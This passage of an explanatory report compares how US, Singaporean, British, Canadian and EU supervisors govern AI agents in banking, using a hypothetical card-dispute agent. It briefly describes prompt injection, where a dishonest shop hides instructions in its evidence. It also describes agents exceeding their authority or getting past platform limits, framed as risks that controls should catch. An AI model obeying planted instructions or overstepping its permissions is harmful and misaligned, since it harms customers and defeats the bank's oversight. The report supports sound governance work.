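Examiners began asking about AI controls before they had a framework for agents. In June, three people familiar with the private discussions told Reuters that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations. The examiners wanted banks to map where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. CNA also lists questions about whether a tool could reach data beyond its authorised limits or infer information it was not supposed to have. Other questions covered kill switches and who had the authority to intervene. Banks also had to explain whether their vendors and subcontractors met the banks' own standards, and how they would leave a vendor after a safety breach.

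By October, regulators' questions dealt more directly with what agents do. A second Reuters report, published by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), said the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had asked large, mid-size and smaller banks what limits they place on AI systems, how they approve and monitor the systems' actions, and whether they can trace and audit an agent's decisions. The agencies also asked what prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank would shut the agent down.

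Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and no agency commented on either. The October questions were mainly about agents used in cyber defence, so they are only indirect evidence of what an examiner would ask about card refunds. In both months, the sources said the regulators were gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

Even so, a bank can use the questions to check whether it is ready for an examination. For the dispute agent, it could answer the question about limits with the $500 ceiling and the list of permitted tools, if it can show what enforces them. The question about audit trails is harder, because a record of the refund and its date is not enough to trace the decision. The bank would need the complaint, the shop's evidence and each tool call in order. To answer the question about shutdown, it should be able to name the person on duty overnight who can stop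 the agent.

Examiners also asked whether banks use technology developed in China. A bank that buys the dispute agent from a vendor may not know which company built the language model inside it, and should find out before it approves the agent.

In June the sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. That is hard to reconcile with footnote 3, which had removed agents from the model risk guidance two months earlier. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had raised the wider problem in a May speech, saying supervisors should assess whether their guidance is fit for the future.

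### The state supervisors' framework

States charter and help supervise most US banks. Their joint body, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, issued an AI framework in September 2026, two months before the OCC published one. Steptoe describes the state framework as a risk-based approach that examiners can use to assess financial institutions' AI activities.

To approve the dispute agent, a state-chartered bank would start with this framework. It would also have to satisfy the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so two sets of examiners might ask about the same agent. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that state-chartered banks and credit unions may also find the OCC's document useful, although the OCC does not examine them.

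### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, is a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI in everyday business. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), it is the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" (SI), the US government's new name for AI, from an executive order published in October. The term includes the systems previously called AI, so the framework can be relevant to agents with ordinary capabilities.

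The OCC wrote the framework to help its examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework creates no new supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and Mayer Brown notes that its wording is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. An approver can therefore use it to predict an examiner's questions, but not as a standard that the bank passes or fails.

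The OCC intends to update the framework regularly, so the bank should record which version it consulted. The agency also disclosed that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A mistaken refund is an operational loss and a misleading letter is a compliance failure, whether a person or an agent caused them. Banks also do not need to define a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of AI risk the board is willing to accept. A board may still choose to set one, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

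#### Control rises with consequence

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. More serious consequences may justify less autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger recovery arrangements. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

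The April guidance doesn't help with this comparison because it excludes the rules-based agent, and also the drafting model if it is generative. The OCC can compare two systems by their consequences without first deciding whether either is a model.

The principle also covers changes that an accuracy test misses, such as a higher refund limit for the dispute agent. Steptoe notes that changing an agent's authority or data access can alter its risk even when the underlying model stays the same. The OCC provides four illustrative risk tiers and seven factors for assigning them to help examiners apply the principle.

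#### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the dispute agent.

| Pillar | Components | For the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | The bank specifies which refunds, card blocks, record changes and letters it allows |
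| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank assesses the harm from a wrongly blocked card or a misdirected letter |
| Control | Human approval and monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | The bank prevents the agent from taking actions it should not take |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human approval and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named executive is responsible for the agent and receives reports on it |
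| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can stop the agent, settle disputes without it and put right any harm |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | The bank gathers evidence that its controls work |

Under the first component, a bank may set out an agent's permitted use in terms it can test. For example, it can test a rule that the agent must never block a card other than the one named in the complaint, but it can't directly test an instruction to "handle disputes appropriately". Mayer Brown also quotes the OCC as saying activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". An examiner could therefore object if the dispute agent accessed an unrelated customer's account, even if it settled the claim correctly.

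The OCC wants human oversight to be effective. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an action or halt the agent. Oversight may become less effective if they have to approve too many actions. If the dispute agent made four changes in each of 10,000 cases a month and a person had to approve every change, the approvals would take about 333 hours at 30 seconds each, which is hardly enough time per change to read the shop's evidence.

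Several components concern failures that ordinary technology checks can miss. An agent may keep running normally while it takes the wrong actions, which monitoring for outages alone would not detect. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a dishonest shop could hide instructions in the evidence it sends to the dispute agent. Morrison Foerster reports that examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. The OCC also considers outside agents that reach a bank through the bank's own channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that files a dispute.

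A bank generally remains responsible for an agent it outsources. The vendor may have built the agent on another company's language model, leaving the bank dependent on a supplier with which it has no contract. According to National Law Review, examiners may consider whether the bank would learn of changes to the model and of incidents at the vendor.

Under the compliance component, the OCC says that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. For the dispute agent, these include the federal rules on disputed charges, mainly Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) adds that the OCC warns specifically about AI systems that give customers false information about fees, rates, account status or policies. After an error, the bank may need to identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person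 and have someone independent verify that it has corrected the harm. If the agent misread one shop's receipts for a week, refunding only the customers who complained would not be enough.

#### Why one validation may not be enough

The component on model risk management restores some of what footnote 3 removed. Morrison Foerster reports that certain principles of model risk management may be useful for developing, validating and monitoring generative and agentic systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the system's possible consequences and rate of change. The bank may also consider whether the system can respond differently to the same input, and how much the system depends on models that outside companies supply or update.

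According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validating such a system at a single point in time may be insufficient. One reason is that the dispute agent can take different steps on identical cases, so validators can run each test case several times to see how much its behaviour varies. Another is that the vendor may later release a new version of the language model. The earlier runs would not show how the agent behaves with that version, so the bank would need to test it again after the change.

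Repeating the full test after every change could be very expensive. If something changed every month and the bank reran the 30,000-case test required by the rule of three each time, it would have to check 360,000 cases a year, three times the number of disputes the agent handles. The bank therefore has to decide which changes justify a full test. The OCC's principle suggests that a new language model or a new power to close accounts deserves much more testing than a corrected telephone number in a standard letter.

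Banks also need to be careful when they use their freedom to adapt how independent validation is, because the OCC links higher consequences to more independent validation. A bank might reasonably let the developers do most of the testing for a tool that only drafts internal notes, but it would have difficulty defending the same arrangement for the dispute agent.

### Was the exclusion restraint or a gap?

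The case for excluding agents begins with the poor fit between the 2011 guidance and the new technology. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the April guidance because it made room for responsible innovation. The article also says that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to large language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects.

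The speed of AI development is another argument for restraint. The sources in CNA's June report said AI was advancing much faster than regulators normally learn about a technology and write rules for it, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, attributes this view to the regulators themselves but argues that banks must still confront the risks.

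Critics object that nothing has replaced the framework. The American Banker article supports the OCC's decision to remove a framework that did not fit, but warns that examiners will keep asking questions and banks will have no text that explains what a good answer looks like. The article also expresses doubt that calling a document "guidance" settles how much force it has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress review and overturn agency rules.

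Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which had spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to withdraw a different set of policies, which make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate that criticism. Her argument was about cyber risk, but it also matters for agents, because a bank that examiners cannot easily criticise has less reason to follow advice that is already optional.

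The OCC's November framework partly addresses the criticism. It appeared less than seven months after the exclusion, and much of it should remain useful as the technology changes because it focuses on consequences. This weakens the claim that AI was moving too fast for any guidance, though that is still a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules. National banks also now have a good idea of what examiners may look at. The OCC's framework does not cover state-chartered banks, but they have the state supervisors' framework.

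According to National Law Review, the OCC sets no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to its risk tiers, so it remains unclear how much control is enough. Two national banks could run identical dispute agents, one with human approval for every card block and the other with human monitoring alone, and neither could tell from the framework whether its controls were sufficient. Each bank has to set its own limit, such as no more than one wrongly blocked account a month, and be ready to show an examiner why it chose that limit and how it knows the agent meets it.

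## Which guidance covers an agent in other countries

Supervisors in Singapore, Britain and Canada define AI or models broadly enough to include agents, while the American agencies left agents out of their guidance on models. The European Union has a binding law on AI, but its strictest duties apply only to certain uses, which include credit scoring but probably not the dispute agent. A bank that runs the same agent in two of these places may therefore have to classify it twice and may reach different results.

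Someone approving an agent needs to know whether the guidance covers agents, whether it binds the bank, when it applies, and what leads to stricter control.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, confirms that this includes AI agents. A bank in Singapore therefore doesn't have to settle whether the dispute agent counts as a model.

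MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS may consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses the institution's risk. They therefore carry more weight than the American guidance, because American regulators said they would not criticise a bank for failing to follow theirs.

The guidelines take effect in two phases, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. From 7 October 2027, institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, which cover the duties of the board and senior management and the systems for identifying AI and assessing its risks. Sections 5 and 6 follow by 7 October 2028 and cover controls over the whole life of an AI system, such as testing, human oversight and cybersecurity, as well as the skills and technology the institution needs. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party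 AI tools* gives the second date as 8 October 2028.

This order is sensible because a bank has to know which AI systems it runs before it can choose controls for them. But it leaves a year in which MAS expects a bank to have assessed the dispute agent's risk but does not yet expect all the matching controls. A bank that learned in November 2027 that its agent could block the wrong accounts would have no good reason to wait until October 2028 to test for it.

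MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agents would be useful, so a bank that approves an agent under the current text will probably have to review that approval later.

#### How autonomy affects the risk assessment

MAS's draft guidelines of November 2025 told institutions to assess AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. MAS's announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), listed these dimensions but did not define them. *Fintech 2026* (Ang and Samynathan, 2026) explains that reliance concerned the degree of human involvement. An institution relied more on the AI when people had less to do before the AI's output took effect.

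According to The Straits Times, the factors in the final guidelines include the possible consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system is given. For example, two versions of the dispute agent might make identical decisions, but one recommends blocking a card and waits for an employee to agree, while the other blocks the card itself. Both would get the same score on an accuracy test, but the second needs stronger controls because it has more autonomy.

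According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, the draft also distinguished inherent risk, which exists before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. Suppose, for illustration, that without controls the dispute agent would wrongly block ten accounts a month at a cost of $5,000 each. The inherent risk is $50,000 a month. If staff must approve every block and they catch eight of the ten mistakes, the residual risk is $10,000 a month. If they are rushed and catch only two, it is $40,000.

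A bank can easily count human approval twice in such an assessment. It might first rate the agent as less autonomous because staff approve its actions, which lowers the inherent risk, and then lower the risk again by treating the same approval as a control. The file should record where the bank counted approval and its evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

Basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough for low-risk uses, where poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm to the institution, its customers or others. The Straits Times gives the examples of drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. Uses with a high impact on customers, such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting, are at the other end of the risk scale. The dispute agent is closer to these high-impact uses, because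 it decides whether customers get their money back and whether their cards work.

#### Agents bought from a vendor

An institution in Singapore remains accountable for AI in the services it delivers, even if another company developed or operates it. Before using such a system, the institution should consider how transparent and explainable the model is and what will happen if the system behaves unexpectedly. Lianhe Zaobao reports that it should also obtain enough assurance from the vendor and add its own controls where that assurance falls short. If the risk still exceeds what its board has agreed to accept, the institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

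A bank that rents the dispute agent can take this last step only if it has prepared for it. Handling 10,000 disputes a month by hand at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or the full-time work of about 16 people. If the bank had moved those staff elsewhere after the launch, suspending the agent would create a growing backlog of disputes.

#### The proposed safeguards for agents

The guidelines describe what institutions should achieve, but give less detail on how to control an agent from one action to the next. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a separate proposal on that subject, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), where "runtime" means while the agent is working. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as an industry white paper developed under BuildFin.ai,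 an MAS programme for AI in finance.

SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. It covers what the agent has authority to do, how the institution assesses a proposed action before it takes effect, and which records the institution keeps so that it can review the action and remedy any harm. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a statement of supervisory expectations, and that it does not anticipate future MAS policy.

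Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that institutions need safeguards that operate in real time because agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene. For example, if the dispute agent proposed to block a card, a separate program could automatically compare the card number with the one in the complaint and stop the action if they differed.

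This kind of checkpoint suits irreversible harm because it can stop an action before it happens. But it can only apply the rules the bank has given it. For example, it would allow an $80 refund to a customer who did make the purchase, because the amount is below $500 and the agent is authorized to issue refunds.

SAFR is also at an early stage. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released a working version of the software for firms to experiment with. A bank can use it to try the design on its own agent, but the release isn't evidence that the design prevents harm in normal business.

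MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said in a speech on 19 November that an agent with more discretion and more impact needs stronger assurance and controls (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). The OCC's framework rests on much the same principle, although the OCC and MAS documents are very different.

Most of the speech concerned agents that work for customers. Chia advised people not to give such agents their account login details. When a bank receives an instruction from one of these agents, it cannot tell whether the agent has the customer's authority or is following the customer's instructions. MAS will therefore help develop a "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank see whom an agent represents and what it may do. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* adds that MAS will set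 up a sandbox (a controlled trial) for agents in company cash management and payments.

Customers' own agents could create a new kind of case for the dispute agent. Suppose a customer's shopping assistant buys the wrong $300 coat and she reports the charge as unauthorised. She gave the assistant her card details but never agreed to this purchase. Chia asked who would be responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions but did not answer. Until a bank has an answer, it would be safer for the dispute agent to pass such cases to staff.

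Singapore also has a framework for agents in every industry, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries, published it in January 2026, according to Mondaq. Its risk factors include whether an agent's actions can be reversed and which data it can access. Under the first factor, the dispute agent's letters to customers would be riskier than its notes in the bank's records, because a letter can't be taken back once it is sent.

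### Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published five principles for model risk management in May 2023 as Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect a year later. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than either American text. Like the 2011 American definition, it covers quantitative methods that apply statistical and other theories to input data, but it also allows the output to be qualitative. The language model inside the dispute agent applies statistical techniques to a complaint and produces words and decisions, so a British bank would find it hard to argue that the agent is not a model.

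The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant parts of the framework to complex rules that materially affect business decisions, even when those rules are not models. A set of several hundred rules that determines which disputes the agent may settle alone could well qualify, unlike a single $500 refund limit, which is hardly complex. The American guidance would exclude even the larger set.

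SS1/23 applies only to British banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It doesn't cover small digital banks without that permission or British branches of foreign banks.

SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so it sets expectations rather than rules, but the PRA can act under its general rules if a bank manages its risks badly. The statement ties the depth of validation to a model's tier, which depends on the model's materiality and complexity. For AI, a bank may also consider how easily people can explain the model and whether the data or design may be biased. Autonomy isn't one of the main factors, so a bank could follow SS1/23 and put both versions of the dispute agent in the same tier, even though only one blocks cards without asking.

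SS1/23's broad definition of a model ensures that someone independent examines the agent, but not that they check its permissions and side effects, because SS1/23 still describes validation mainly as an assessment of a model's design, data and performance. When applied to agents, much of it has the same weaknesses as the 2011 American guidance.

Binding rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, fill part of this gap. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. The duty applies whether a person or a machine causes the harm. If a bank released the dispute agent without a remedy after tests had shown that it sometimes blocks the wrong account, the bank would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The Senior Managers Regime also makes named executives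 personally accountable for their areas of the bank.

The FCA has preferred to rely on these rules instead of writing new ones for AI. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance in the long term, including through systems that act on a consumer's behalf. That month, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer rules apply to AI. The FCA's position lets firms adapt, but a bank approving a dispute agent has to decide for itself what rate of wrong blocks is acceptable under a duty to avoid foreseeable harm.

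### Canada

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took an approach between Britain's and Singapore's. It kept a single framework for models and added AI to it. Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks.

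E-23 defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results. The definition explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods. Because it refers to "results" rather than estimates, it can cover a system whose result is an action, such as issuing a refund.

OSFI's guidelines set expectations and are not laws, but OSFI can use its supervisory powers against an institution that manages its risks poorly. An institution gives each model a risk rating, which determines how much review, approval and monitoring the model receives. The factors include the model's complexity, its autonomy, its effect on customers and the size of the business that depends on it. The dispute agent's rating should therefore rise if the bank stops requiring human approval for card blocks, even if the software stays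 the same.

Under E-23, a Canadian bank can validate a dispute agent and any fraud score it uses within one framework, rather than treating AI separately, so its validators can examine how an error in one affects the other. The American guidance covers only the score. But E-23's principles are general because they have to apply to both a mortgage scorecard and an agent, so the bank must decide how to test a series of actions.

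### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the only text in this comparison that is a law with its own penalties. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with some autonomy and produce outputs, including decisions, that influence its surroundings. An agent easily fits that definition. But most of the demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The main high-risk category for banks is systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, with an exemption for systems that detect financial fraud.

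The dispute agent does neither of the listed things when it settles a claim, so it is probably not high-risk. A scorecard that only advises a loan officer would be high-risk if it counts as an AI system under the act. The classification therefore depends on a system's purpose much more than on its power to act. The agent's classification could change if the bank also had it decide whether a customer with many disputes should keep her credit limit, because it might then be assessing creditworthiness.

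The act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no numerical threshold. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The provider must also make the system resilient to errors and to attempts to manipulate it. For an agent, an accuracy figure alone would be a poor guide to how serious its errors are.

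The duties on human oversight suit agents better. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The people overseeing it must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. These measures must match the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The bank that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own scorecard has both sets of duties.

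These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. For credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives banks a reason to keep old scorecards unchanged. An agent whose supplier updates it every few months would be much less likely to remain exempt.

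Banking supervisors have mostly explained how the act fits with existing law. In November 2025, the European Banking Authority compared the act with EU banking and payments rules and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, added expectations on machine learning to its guide to internal models in July 2025, but that guide concerns models for calculating capital.

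For the dispute agent, two other EU laws may matter more than the AI Act. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and covers the technology that banks depend on, whether or not it uses AI. It requires banks to manage the risk of failures, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A customer whose account the agent has blocked could argue that this restriction applies and ask for a person to review the decision, though the case is weaker for an $80 refund.

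Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes Singapore's draft as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but detailed enough to require major work from institutions. The draft may still be more demanding than the Act for an agent that settles disputes, because the Act's strictest part does not apply to such an agent.

### The Financial Stability Board

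The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, but it cannot bind banks or its own members. Its 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed practices for financial institutions. The report asked, among other things, whether the practices struck the right balance between the risks of all forms of AI and those of emerging ones. In its *Response to Consultation*, the Singaporean agency IMDA put its comments on both the risks and the completeness of the practices in a separate answer about agents.

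The FSB usually affects banks indirectly, when national supervisors adopt its ideas. An approver should therefore base the approval on national texts and use the report as a sign of where national guidance may converge.

### The frameworks side by side

The table compares the main national and EU texts. The final column gives the date from which each applies.

| Text | Are agents in scope? | Does it bind? | What leads to stricter control? | When? |
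|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: OCC framework | Yes | No | Possible consequences of failure or misuse | November 2026 |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | Yes, expressly | No, but MAS may consider compliance | Consequences and autonomy | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Singapore: SAFR | Yes, only agents | No | What the agent has authority to do | Published July 2026, voluntary |
| Britain: SS1/23 | Probably, through a broad definition of a model | No, but the PRA expects compliance | Materiality and complexity | May 2024 |
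| Canada: E-23 | Probably, through a definition that includes AI | No, but OSFI expects compliance | Risk rating, including autonomy | May 2027 |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, but strict duties cover only listed uses | Yes | Purpose of the system | December 2027 for credit scoring |

### Running the dispute agent in two countries

Suppose an American national bank also uses the dispute agent at its Singapore branch, where customers raise 1,000 disputes a month. The bank can do some of the work once, because it can use the same record of each tool call, the same program to enforce the refund limit and the same mechanism for stopping the agent in both places.

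Under the draft Singapore guidelines, a branch or subsidiary could use its foreign parent's AI framework, as Mondaq notes. But if the parent based that framework on the April 2026 American guidance, it may not cover agents at all. The bank would then need either a wider framework at head office or a separate one for Singapore. In any case, it must assess the agent's risk again for the branch, because the customers, the possible harm and the degree of human approval may all differ.

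The bank also has to repeat part of the testing in Singapore. Complaints there may come in other languages and involve other shops and types of fraud, so clean results on American disputes are only weak evidence of how the agent will handle them. The branch receives 1,000 disputes a month. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 clean cases, or three months of work, to rule out an average of more than one harmful action a month. The test takes as long as in the United States, but the rate of harmful actions it rules out is ten times as high. To give customers in Singapore the same protection as Americans, the branch would need 30,000 clean cases, or two and a half years of disputes. The bank could shorten this with realistic test cases or keep human approval at the branch for longer.

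Because laws on disputed payments differ, an agent that handles them needs separate instructions and tests for each country. In the United States, Regulation E generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a disputed debit card payment, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer. In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities. An agent that waits eight days for the shop's evidence before refunding the customer could comply with the US rule but break the EU one.

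A bank also needs people in each country who are responsible for the agent. A reviewer in New York may not know Singapore's rules and would be off duty during much of Singapore's business day, so the Singapore branch needs its own trained reviewers and someone with authority to stop the agent locally. When the supplier releases a new language model, staff in both countries have to decide whether their earlier approval still holds.

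A bank can avoid some duplication by applying the stricter requirement everywhere. This works for human approval of card blocks, since no country in the comparison forbids it. It works less well for deadlines, because an American bank that refunded every claim by the next business day would pay many customers before it had the evidence to judge their claims.

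## Recording an agent, assigning an owner and setting its risk tier

Before a bank tests an agent, it has to record what it is approving, name someone accountable for the agent and decide how much checking it needs. These decisions shape the validators' work. If the inventory describes the dispute agent only as a vendor's language model, the validators will probably test how well it reads complaints and may never check which accounts it can block.

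### The unit to record

Listing the language model is the simplest choice, because one model may run many agents and the vendor's evidence about it can serve for all of them. But the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent that can only read data in a test environment as a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems.

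Their unit is therefore the deployment, which consists of the model, the software around it, its tools, its credentials, where it runs, its owner and the date this combination took effect. If the bank raises the dispute agent's refund limit, it has a new deployment, even though the vendor has changed nothing.

The bank still needs a list of its language models, linked to the agents that use them. When a supplier withdraws a version or finds a fault in it, staff can then trace every affected agent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on the same model can all fail together, so a bank with 40 of them does not have 40 independent risks.

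An agent may also call other agents. Suppose the dispute agent cannot close an account but can send requests to an account-maintenance agent that can. An entry that covers only the dispute agent's own tools would omit this indirect access. Hsu and colleagues propose that the bank record what the account-maintenance agent may do on the dispute agent's behalf, who may delegate tasks, and how credentials pass between the agents.

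A scorecard's entry already covers its purpose, inputs, outputs, owner and validation dates. The table shows what the dispute agent's entry needs in addition.

| Extra field | Entry for the dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Language model | Supplier, version and hosting company |
| Instructions | Version number and date of the last change |
| Tools | Transaction search, shop evidence, refunds, card blocks, customer record, letters |
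| Permitted actions | Refund up to $500; block the card named in the complaint; add notes; write to the customer |
| Prohibited actions | Close an account; change an address; block any other card |
| Reach of its credentials | Number of accounts it could technically change |
| Autonomy | Which actions need human approval and which do not |
| Other agents | Those it can call and those that can call it |
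| Fallback | Who settles disputes if the bank stops the agent |
| Changes that cancel the approval | New language model, new tool, higher refund limit |

Mayer Brown reports that the OCC envisages a similar inventory, which links each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements.

The row on credentials often matters most, because it can contradict the row on permitted actions. A policy may allow the agent to change one customer's record at a time while its credentials let it change any of them. Hsu and colleagues suggest recording whether each entry came from a measurement, the system's settings, a signed document, the owner's word or no source at all. An approver can then see whether software enforces a limit or the limit is only stated.

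### How inventories miss agents

An agent may go unrecorded if the form's first question is whether the system is a model under the April 2026 guidance. The correct answer for the dispute agent is no, and a careful employee may then stop filling in the form. The form should instead ask what the system can read and change.

Other agents enter a bank without a purchase or a project. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, warns that a vendor could add AI features to an old product without the bank noticing the new risks. The product's entry would look complete because the bank approved the product years ago.

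Employees also build agents themselves and can change them the same day. According to Hsu and colleagues, BNY, a large American bank, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on Eliza, its internal AI platform. If each made one agent and registering it took an hour, registration alone would take 11 people a full year.

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose finding agents automatically. A program scans the configuration files that define each agent and records its language model, its tools, a fingerprint of its instructions and any other agents it depends on. The scan runs on a schedule and whenever someone changes a file. If an agent relies on a system missing from the inventory, a person must investigate before the agent can be approved.

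Such a scan can only find agents whose files the bank holds, so it will miss many of those inside vendors' products. The bank can also search for the accounts that agents use. Any agent that issues refunds, for example, needs an account on the payment system, and the bank's security staff can list every account there that belongs to software rather than a person. An account that nobody can match to an inventory entry may belong to an unrecorded agent.

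For agents that employees build on a shared platform, Hsu and colleagues suggest that the bank first approve limits on what any agent built there can do, such as barring agents from moving money without human approval, and enforce those limits in software. Each agent's entry then refers to them. If a single agent gets past the limits, it disproves the claim that they contain every agent on the platform, and every approval that relied on that claim lapses. The limits address only containment, so an agent that stays within them may still do its work badly.

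### Agent reliability profiles

Hsu and colleagues also propose a standard format for reporting on an agent, the Agent Reliability Profile. It contains one claim that tests can disprove, namely that a given deployment works reliably within stated limits. They write the limits of a deployment *D* as

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*).

*T* is the agent's autonomy and *O* is the setting it works in, including the task, the customers and the country. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls around it. For the dispute agent, *O* might be card disputes from personal customers in the United States. A complaint from a business customer would then fall outside the claim, and the agent should pass it to staff.

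Autonomy runs from T0 to T4. At T0 the system only reads or suggests. At T1 it helps with one action at a time when a person asks. At T2 it carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves each material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. At T4 it acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits. A dispute agent that refunds and blocks cards by itself is at T3 or T4, depending on what happens when it cannot continue.

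The bank must support a T2 rating with evidence. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept nearly everything within seconds and never edit or reject a proposal, Hsu and colleagues would rate the agent T3, regardless of what its settings require.

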